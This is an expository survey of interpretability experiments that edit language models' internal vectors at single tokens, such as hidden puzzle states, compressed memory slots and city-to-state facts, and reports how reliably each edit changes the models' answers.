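To edit a piece of information inside an ordinary language model, you first have to find where the model stores it. Training can fix that location in advance. Shih and colleagues trained models to write down the state of a small puzzle after every move, then changed that state inside the network at one token without changing the written text. In 80–91% of cases, the main model's next prediction fit the changed state rather than the written one.

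### The puzzle

Each state has two parts, a visible value and a hidden bit. The visible value is one of four cells in a two-by-two grid. Every move flips one of the cell's two coordinates, so counting flips gives the final cell. The hidden bit, 0 or 1, depends on the order of the moves, so the same moves in a different order can lead to the same cell with the opposite bit. The bit is "hidden" only because counting flips doesn't reveal it; the model writes it down along with the cell.

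The rules come from the two non-commutative groups with eight elements, the quaternion group $Q_8$ and the dihedral group $D_8$. Each state is an element of the group, and a move $m_t$ multiplies the previous state:

$$s_t = m_t\, s_{t-1}.$$

In $Q_8$, making the move T twice returns the puzzle to its original cell but flips the hidden bit. In $D_8$, it restores both the cell and the bit.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and sequences of up to six moves. One version of the model learned to write out every intermediate state before its final answer. A second version trained on the same sequences but learned to give only the final answer, and a third had no training on the puzzle.

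### One edit, step by step

Suppose the puzzle follows the $Q_8$ rules, starts in cell 00 with hidden bit 0, and has two T moves. The researchers give the model the correct trace as far as the state after the first T. At layer 12 of 28, they take the vector $z$ at the token that shows this state's hidden bit, and change it to

$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the written state, and $\tilde s$ has the same cell but the opposite bit. $\mu$ is the average vector at this token for a given state, so the difference in brackets is the typical change from one state to the other. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of that change in $U$, a *state subspace* with 16 of the 3,584 dimensions. The researchers found $U$ on separate examples by comparing states that share a cell but differ in the hidden bit.

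The printed bit stays the same, and so do all the moves in the prompt. The model then predicts the hidden bit after the second move. The right prediction depends on that move, as a comparison with Z, the move that undoes T, shows:

| Second move | Next bit if the model uses the written state | Next bit if it uses the edited state |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

An edit that merely favoured "0" would give the right result for T and the wrong one for Z.

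### What the model did

The model trained to write its states predicted the bit that followed from the edited state 80% of the time in $Q_8$ and 91% of the time in $D_8$. With edits in 16 random dimensions, or in the dimensions outside the state subspace, it predicted that bit only about 2% of the time, because it continued from the original state. With edits within the state subspace, the other two versions predicted the bit close to 50% of the time. They were in effect guessing, because they couldn't reliably work out the next bit even without an edit.

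Shih and colleagues ran two further tests. In the *move-swap* test, they kept the edited state and changed the next move. The *conflicting-continuation* test is the control against copying described in the earlier paint example. For it, they took the replacement from a real run that was in the edited state but had a different next move, which led to the opposite bit.

The researchers repeated all three tests on Mistral 7B. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that would be correct if the state had changed. For the last two tests, they report the gap between the two possible answers, which converts directly into these frequencies.

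| Test | Qwen, $Q_8$ | Qwen, $D_8$ | Mistral, $Q_8$ | Mistral, $D_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Follows the actual move after a move swap | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Follows the current move, not the copied continuation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

This is strong evidence that the edit changes what the model perceives. The change is about as large as the natural difference between two states, and its effects depend on the next move, as the rules require. A fixed answer bias would fail the second test, and a copied answer would fail the third.

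The puzzle makes the test easier because, in both groups, flipping the hidden bit now always flips it after the next move, whatever that move is. The edit therefore only has to reverse the bit the model would otherwise have written. Changing the cell as well would be a harder test, because the effect on the next hidden bit would then depend on the move.

### Does the change last?

In a follow-up, Qwen wrote its own trace, and the researchers kept only runs with no mistakes up to the edited token. That left 46% of the runs in $Q_8$ and 77% in $D_8$. The next bit followed the edited state 90% of the time in $D_8$ but 66% in $Q_8$, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set beforehand.

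The change usually persisted. In $D_8$, each of the next three states matched the edited version of events about 86% of the time, and the final answer matched it 85% of the time. For $Q_8$, the figures were 70–73% and 72%. Some persistence is expected, because once the model has written a changed state, it can read that state from the text in later steps. But the original bit was still in the trace and the moves were still in the prompt, so the model could have recovered the original state.

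A single token may be enough partly because few parts of the network use it. In $Q_8$, blocking one attention link at layer 22, from the hidden-bit token to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect. In $D_8$, blocking the same link removed only 24%, and blocking a set of four links removed 69%. Editing one token can therefore work even when several routes carry its information onward.

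The edit also didn't need all 16 dimensions, since one direction was enough in $Q_8$ and two were enough in $D_8$. In $D_8$, the direction along which the vectors varied most didn't work alone, so someone who kept only that direction would have wrongly concluded that the token couldn't be edited.

### A function vector on the same puzzle

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for the $Q_8$ model. They chose the five attention heads whose average outputs most strongly pushed the prediction towards the other bit. For each cell, they took the difference between the heads' outputs for the two bits, multiplied it by eight, and added it at the same token and layer as before. This edit produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples, not far below the state edit's 80%.

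The two edits look quite different inside the network. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254. Only 5.7–13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the state subspace. The researchers conclude that the function vector isn't a direct write into that subspace, although they allow that later layers might turn it into one.

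A rough calculation suggests that the small overlap could still matter. Multiplying 2.19 by 0.254 gives about 0.56, so the function vector has a component along the state edit that is a little over half as long as the edit itself. Because the state edit goes from one state's average to the other's, this component alone would pass the midpoint, which might be enough to change the bit in many examples. Testing the function vector with that component removed would show whether it works by a different mechanism.

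This function vector was also much closer to natural size than the ones for verb tenses and translation.

### Written results as variables

Models that reason in writing also leave intermediate results in their text. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested whether later steps use these results. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to multiply long numbers digit by digit and to find the path with the highest total through a grid of numbers. They then replaced one number in the model's working, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue.

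In one example, the model was calculating 8493 × 7. The first step is 3 × 7 = 21, so it wrote the digit 1 and carried 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model gave 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is the result a carry of 4 produces.

Some edits failed because the model had learned a shortcut. While it was multiplying 7967 by 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the product didn't. The model had apparently learned to copy any number multiplied by 1 instead of assembling the result from the digits. Shortcuts like this caused the largest group of failures in multiplication, where edits succeeded less often than in the grid task.

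Changing the text is easier than changing a vector behind unchanged text, because a text edit removes the original number that the model could otherwise read. But a model can write down an intermediate value and never use it, and then neither kind of edit would work.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version in which one special token held a whole number, with each digit encoded as a row of zeros and a single one. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, though it fell by 9 percentage points on four-by-five grids. Because the code is known, an editor could in principle write any number into such a token, but the researchers didn't test this. They made replacements only in ordinary text.

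### Continuous thoughts

Some models reason partly without words. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its final vector at one position back in as the next input. These vectors, called *continuous thoughts*, seem like ideal places to edit because they are meant to carry intermediate results.

Continuous thoughts had surprisingly little influence in tests published in December 2025. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on logic puzzles, using either written reasoning or five continuous thoughts. They then asked the models MMLU exam questions and swapped the reasoning between questions.

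| Model | Accuracy, written reasoning swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy, continuous thoughts swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

In a second test, the researchers shifted the vectors of the reasoning tokens towards a cheerful personality. In Qwen2.5, editing written reasoning raised the share of suitably cheerful answers from 8% to 94%, but editing continuous thoughts raised it only from 7.5% to 9.5%.

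The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Written reasoning may state the answer, in which case a swap gives the model another question's answer. It is also usually much longer than five tokens, so there is more of it to edit. And the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, not on exam questions that they could often answer without any reasoning. The results show that continuous thoughts had little effect on these models' answers on these tasks, but they don't rule out that such thoughts can hold an editable state.

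One small model did depend on its continuous thoughts. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used a related method called CODI to train a three-layer transformer on chains of arithmetic, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. Given 3, 4 and 5, the model has to compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. It has six continuous thoughts to do this before answering.

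The researchers swapped vectors between prompts that ended in the same number but had different intermediate results. For example, a prompt with 2, 4 and 5 has an intermediate result of 9 and an answer of 46. If swapping in its vector makes the model answer 46 to the other prompt, the swap succeeds. Swaps succeeded 90.1% of the time at the marker before the thoughts, 80.1% at the first thought, 71.5% at the second and 0.5% at the fifth.

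Two findings suggest that the swapped vector carried the intermediate 9 rather than the finished answer, 46. A classifier couldn't read the last number from the thoughts, and restoring the thoughts never repaired a run in which that number was wrong. The model seems to get this number directly from the prompt when it answers.

Classifiers could read the intermediate result from all six thoughts, including the late ones where swapping did nothing. Those swaps probably failed because earlier thoughts also held the result. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one thought, accuracy stayed between 80% and 97% for any of the first four. A swap at the fifth thought leaves those earlier copies intact, while a swap at the opening marker changes the result before it is copied.

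The mechanism broke down on harder versions of the task. With chains of four or more steps, the thoughts held only the last one or two intermediate results. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even those results were no longer readable.

Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information the arithmetic discards. Modulo 50, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30, so the model no longer needs to store which of the two it had. Modulo a prime, multiplying by a nonzero number never merges two values, so the model has to keep track of the whole history. A token may therefore be editable on tasks that let the model compress the history, but useless for editing on similar tasks that don't.

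How much a model relies on its hidden reasoning also varies between training methods. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) replaced a model's hidden reasoning with reasoning from an adversarially altered question. Accuracy fell from 27.33% to 1.00% with CoLaR, but only from 24.33% to 23.67% with RoT.

### Giving the model a reason to read the token

Experiments with vision-language models help explain why a model may ignore tokens that its designers meant it to use. Some of these models produce a few continuous "visual thoughts" before answering. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on two benchmarks. They replaced the thoughts with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or left them out. For every model and benchmark, at least one of these changes altered accuracy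 by no more than two percentage points. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also concludes that such tokens hardly help.

Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data. The visual thoughts mostly encoded a close-up of part of the picture, which the model could already see. They tested this explanation by retraining one of the models with that part of the picture masked, so that only the visual thoughts contained it.

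| Training pictures | Accuracy with the right visual thoughts | With uninformative ones |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79% | 78–80% |
| Relevant part masked | 75% | 59–61% |

Masking made the model use the tokens, much as masked fine-tuning made Chameleon get its visual information from somewhere other than [EOI].

The researchers then tried a less artificial task with rotated shapes like Tetris pieces. The picture contained everything the model needed, but the visual thoughts showed the shapes already rotated. Accuracy was 86% with the right thoughts and 30% with thoughts from another puzzle, compared with 25% for guessing. So a model can rely on the token even when the information is also in the input. It may be enough that reading the token is much easier than working out the result again, which would also fit the state-tracking puzzle, where the moves were always in view.

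When the model produced its own visual thoughts for the shapes, it scored only 33%. The researchers found that, across several models, these thoughts were nearly the same for every input. So a token can control the answer when an experimenter fills it in, even if the model hasn't learned to put anything useful there.

### Gist and memory tokens

Gist tokens go further by becoming the model's only source for the prompt's content. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) introduced the method, which places one or more extra tokens after a prompt. According to *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025), gist tokens in the original design can read the context before them, but the question and answer can read only the gist tokens. This is like giving the comma a weight of 1 in the earlier example of weighted reading.

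The design therefore guarantees that replacing everything stored at the gist tokens with the contents from another document will make the model answer from that document. CLIP's design gives the same kind of guarantee for the class token's final vector. It remains uncertain whether an editor can find and change one fact among all those stored in the same vectors.

*InComeS* (2025) avoids this difficulty by giving each new fact its own gist token. The model reads the fact once, discards the words, and keeps only what it stored at the gist token to answer later questions. Someone can then add a fact by adding a token, without altering an existing summary.

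In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025), one trained token reproduced nearly all the behaviour that a long set of instructions had caused. The same study found that a model may be able to reconstruct the instructions from a token without following them. Checking an edit to a larger summary would therefore take some care, because a model that recites the edited fact correctly may still fail to use it when answering a question.

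*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023) replaces a long text with a small set of vectors called *memory slots*. The closest thing to a direct edit is a change to these slots. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that compression made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that adding a refusal-related direction to the slots restored much of the lost refusal behaviour. This edit changes how the model responds to a whole class of requests and can affect every slot.

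A factual test could start with two documents that differ only in the date of one event. The editor would add the difference between their gist vectors to the gist of a third document that mentions the same event. The editor would then ask the model about the date, how long ago the event happened, and the rest of the third document.

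## Can one detail be changed without disturbing the rest?

The [EOI] swap replaced a whole vector. Changing one detail inside a vector is harder, but researchers have changed the U.S. state that a model associates with Dallas, or one word of a sentence, and the models' answers often changed to match. The researchers rarely checked what else the edit had changed.

Suppose an editor wants a model to treat "The spy helped the poet" as "The astronaut helped the poet". A test of precision has to check that the model now names the astronaut when asked who helped the poet, that its answers about unrelated facts, such as who received the help, stay the same, and that its writing stays fluent. The natural standard for all three is the same model's output when someone actually types "astronaut".

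Replacing a whole vector can change one detail without disturbing the rest if the replacement comes from a text that differs only in the word for that detail. But this requires running the model on the changed text first, and for a picture it would require a second photograph identical in every other respect. Editing only part of the vector could avoid the need for a second text or photograph.

### A formula for the vector at a full stop

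In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested whether a full stop's vector is close to a sum of terms, one for each word before it. Adding up word vectors alone would give "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" the same total. The researchers therefore pair each word, or *filler*, with a *role* such as subject or object:

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

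Here $f_i$ is a vector for the filler and $r_i$ is a vector for its role. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, giving a grid of numbers. $W$ turns the sum of these grids into a vector of the right size, and $b$ is a constant.

A small invented example shows how this keeps the words apart. Let "spy" be (2, 1) and "poet" be (0, 3), with (1, 0) for the subject role and (0, 1) for the object role. Leaving out the verb, the sum is

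$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{spy, subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{poet, object}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The subject fills the left column and the object fills the right. If "astronaut" is (1, 1), subtracting the spy's term and adding the astronaut's changes the left column to (1, 1) and leaves the poet alone. In a real model, the edit is

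$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W\big((f_{\text{astronaut}} - f_{\text{spy}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big).$$

$W$ spreads this change across the vector, so nearly every number is different even though the poet's term stays the same. Once the researchers have fitted $W$, the fillers and the roles, they can put in a new subject without running the model on a second sentence.

### Full-stop edits that a separate decoder judged

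To find out what a full stop holds, the researchers trained a small transformer, called a decoder, to reconstruct the preceding sentence from the full stop's vector alone. They trained decoders for seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, at five depths in each. The decoders recovered every simple sentence of the "spy helped the poet" type. This was a fairly easy test, because the decoder only had to identify two nouns from a list of 80 and one verb from a list of 16. When the sentences were more varied, the decoders usually reproduced more than half of them word for word.

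The researchers used the formula to edit the full stops' vectors. They made 1,000 edits that replaced one noun in a two-clause sentence and 1,000 that replaced one word in a five-word list. The decoders read the intended result from the edited vectors nearly as accurately as they read unedited ones. Because a decoder writes out the whole sentence, damage to the other words would have shown up.

These edits changed what a decoder read, but the language models never had to act on them. Decoders can even be more accurate on artificial vectors than on the model's own. For varied sentences in GPT-OSS 20B's middle layer, accuracy was 96% on vectors computed from the formula and 71% on the model's own. For OLMo 2 13B, one of the seven models, the earlier test that replaced "actor" with "linguist" gave no sign that the model retrieves such a word from the full stop.

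### Edits that changed GPT-OSS's own answers

For GPT-OSS 20B, the researchers also measured the model's own behaviour, but they edited many positions to do so. Their formula for this model assumes that every token holds information about itself and all earlier tokens. Changing "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." therefore means editing "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop in each of 25 layers, or at least 125 vectors. In one task, the model has to rewrite the sentence in the passive. If the edit works, it should write "The poet was helped by the astronaut."

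Across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. The table shows some of them, with 100 edits of each kind.

| Task | Change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | One number, such as the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Python code | One item in a list | 99% |
| Python code | Which function the program calls | 95% |
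| Past to present tense | Moving an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Past to present tense | Moving a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2% |

In the grammar tasks, the answer repeats the rest of the sentence, so the edit counts as a success only if the other words stay the same. That makes these tasks a reasonable check of whether the edit preserves unrelated facts within the sentence, but they don't test fluency in open-ended writing.

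McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the tokens of the word being changed. This worked almost as well for replacing a word, but much less well for moving one to a different place in the sentence. A word's identity seems to stay mostly at its own token, while information about structure spreads to others. As in the rhyme experiments, though, changing a word's vector in every layer is close to retyping the word.

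Another control tested whether the edits depend on grammar or only move words to a new position. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", "popular" is the fifth word. Moving it next to "librarian" makes it the eighth word in both, but its grammatical role changes differently. The researchers applied each sentence's vector to the other sentence. Matching vectors worked at least 94% of the time in every pair they tested. In half of the comparisons, mismatched vectors almost always failed, but in the worst case they succeeded 61% of the time.

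### Swapping Texas for California

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, edited a fact that the prompt never mentions. They gave Gemma 3 4B the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". To answer, it can first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers edited the vector at "Dallas" in layer 21 of 34, replacing its "Texas" component with one for "California":

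$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (h\cdot d_{\text{old}})\,d_{\text{old}} + s\,\lvert h\cdot d_{\text{old}}\rvert\, d_{\text{new}}.$$

The vectors $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are directions for the two words, each of length 1. The strength $s$ was 4, so the new component was four times as large as the one it replaced. The model's answer then changed to "Sacramento", with a probability of 89%.

The simplest direction for a word is the vector that the output layer uses to score it. The researchers got better results from the *J-lens*, which estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the output, averaged over many texts. Its direction for "California" is the change that would most raise that word's score after passing through the remaining layers. The table shows how often each edit produced the new capital.

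| Edit | U.S. states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| State or country at the city's name, J-lens direction | 92% | 98% |
| Same edit, output-layer direction | 38% | 25% |
| City instead of state or country, J-lens direction | 65% | 85% |
| State or country at the last token, J-lens direction | At most 8% | At most 22% |

Random edits never worked. In the last row, "Texas" is also readable at the last token, but swapping it there made the model answer "California". The edit at "Dallas" seems to supply a state that later computation uses to find the capital. This is good evidence that the edit changes what the model perceives, at least in the U.S. examples. With foreign cities, the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country did, so the model may have memorised a direct link between city and capital.

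The method works better for some kinds of words than others. When the prompt named a country and asked for its capital, swapping the country succeeded 73% of the time. For antonyms and translations, the method succeeded at most 7% of the time, even though copying the whole vector from another prompt worked in 80–88% of cases. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that an averaged direction works better for names, which mean much the same in every context, than for words with many senses.

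In the country test, the swap changed the vector by only 1–5% of its length. Even a small change can affect other facts, and the experiment scored only the capital. A fuller test would also check who governs the state that contains Dallas and which football team plays in Dallas. The first answer should change to California's governor, and the second should stay the same.

### Choosing the edit from its effect

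Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, calculate a new edit for each prompt instead of using an averaged direction. They take the vector at a chosen token and run it through the remaining layers, using attention knockout to stop it from drawing on earlier tokens. They then calculate how each number in the vector affects $S$, the log-odds of a chosen word at the end of the prompt. With $g$ as the gradient of $S$, the edit is

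$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{S^{*} - S(h)}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + 0.0001}\; g.$$

$S^{*}$ is the target log-odds. If $S$ were linear, this would be almost exactly the shortest step that reaches the target. To replace one concept with another, the researchers target probabilities of 1% for the old word and 99% for the new one. They then insert the edited vector into an ordinary run with nothing blocked.

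The score is the new word's gain minus the old word's gain, divided by two. A word counts if it is among the ten most likely next words. The score is averaged over edits at every layer, including layers where an edit would be unlikely to work.

| Task | Qwen3.5 9B, iLens | Best alternative | Gemma 3 12B, iLens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a hidden step, as in the Dallas question | 47.1 | 26.1 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
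| Change an item the model was told to think of | 20.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Change one concept and ask several questions | 26.3 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The last task comes closest to testing precision. If the edit replaces France with China, the answers about the capital, language and continent should all change. iLens did better than the alternatives on this task, but its score was low in Gemma.

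The method also worked on pictures of a single coloured object. In OmniGen2, which can both read and generate images, the method scored about 50 when only the most likely word counted, while the best alternative scored below 10.

These scores can't show whether an edit is precise, because they depend only on the old and new words and would not reflect damage to unrelated facts or to fluency. An edit that ruined the output could score up to 50 just by removing the old word. iLens does more than remove the old word, since it also scored 17.8 in Qwen on a task with no old word to remove.

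### Giving each object its own token

Editing one detail should be easier if each object has its own token. Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?*, built such a system for aerial photographs. They averaged an image encoder's features over each object, added the object's position and size, and gave the language model these tokens instead of the usual image patches. Someone can then remove a ship by deleting its token, move it by changing its position information, or add one from another photograph. The researchers trained only a small network that connects the encoder to the language model.

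They measured side effects by making a comparable edit that shouldn't change the answer. For deletion, the score is

$$\big(\text{fall in } p(\text{yes}) \text{ after deleting the object}\big) - \big(\text{fall after deleting an irrelevant one}\big),$$

where the question asks whether such an object is present. An edit that merely disrupts the model should lower both terms and score close to 0.

| Training | Crowded scenes | Sparse scenes |
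|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions about images | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Ordinary questions plus edited examples | 0.044 | 0.510 |

After ordinary training, deleting an object from a crowded scene had almost no specific effect, even though the model could answer questions from these tokens with 92–96% of the accuracy of a matching system that used image patches. Giving an object its own token therefore doesn't ensure that the model will respond to the token's removal. Training on edited examples helped with all three operations, but the learned response to added objects carried over poorly to object types missing from those examples.

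The deletion score also depended on how the researchers divided up the picture. On small crops of crowded scenes, the score after edit training was 0.408 when they detected the objects first, but 0.002 when they used every region that an automatic segmentation tool proposed. Such a tool can split one object into several regions, and deleting one region's token then leaves the object's other tokens in place.

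### Edits that open an unused pathway

Even an edit with the right effect may work through a pathway that the model wasn't using, as in the two-unit network described earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues write the misleading direction as

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

The two parts correspond to the unit that connects to nothing and the dormant unit.

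The same arithmetic could also mean that the network contains two real signals and that patching reveals one of them. The direction $(v_{\text{disconnected}} - v_{\text{dormant}})/\sqrt2$ also varies with the input, and its effect on the output exactly cancels that of $v$. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many parts of a network would contain pairs of signals that cancel. They expect the problem mainly inside MLPs and consider edits to the residual stream less prone to it, which is somewhat reassuring for edits at full stops and [EOI].

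In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

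*Whose Effect Is It?* offers a control that doesn't depend on who is right about the definition. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching all of it:

$$\text{effect of the part} + \text{effect of the rest} \approx \text{effect of the whole}.$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-unit example, the part contributes +½ and the rest −½, so the whole has no effect.

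Training can favour such parts. On film reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the researchers trained a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible. Patching it just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input. An editor can check for this by patching the whole vector at the same place.

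Zahedi and colleagues compared their swaps with copying the whole vector. The swaps succeeded 62–79% as often on simple facts and about as often in the Dallas test. These results give no sign that the swaps had a stronger effect than a whole-vector copy, but success rates would not necessarily show one, because a narrow success counts the same as an overwhelming one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared iLens with other ways of editing part of a vector, but not with a whole-vector copy. That comparison would be useful because iLens aims for a probability of 99%, which may be higher than a real change of input would produce.

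### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector that works may be one of many that would work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with a linear approximation. If $J$ gives the change in the logits for a small change $v$ at some layer, and $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv.$$

Adding $v_0$ doesn't change the output, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether $v$ is the model's own direction for honesty or politeness. The researchers describe the limit as "representational, not functional", meaning steering can still work.

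They tested this by adding random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Separate classifiers then rated the text. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both negligible by convention. In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, so the vectors weren't always interchangeable.

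Their logit measurements show why a trait score is a poor test of precision. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the logits 85–105% as much as steering did in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama.

An edit vector can do harm through components that don't affect the trait score but change something else. To detect them, an editor could ask questions whose answers should stay the same and compare the full output probabilities with those from a run on text that actually contains the change. Adding random vectors of the same length as the edit would show how much disturbance to expect from any edit of that size. The editor doesn't need to find a unique vector, because a component that never affects any output is harmless.
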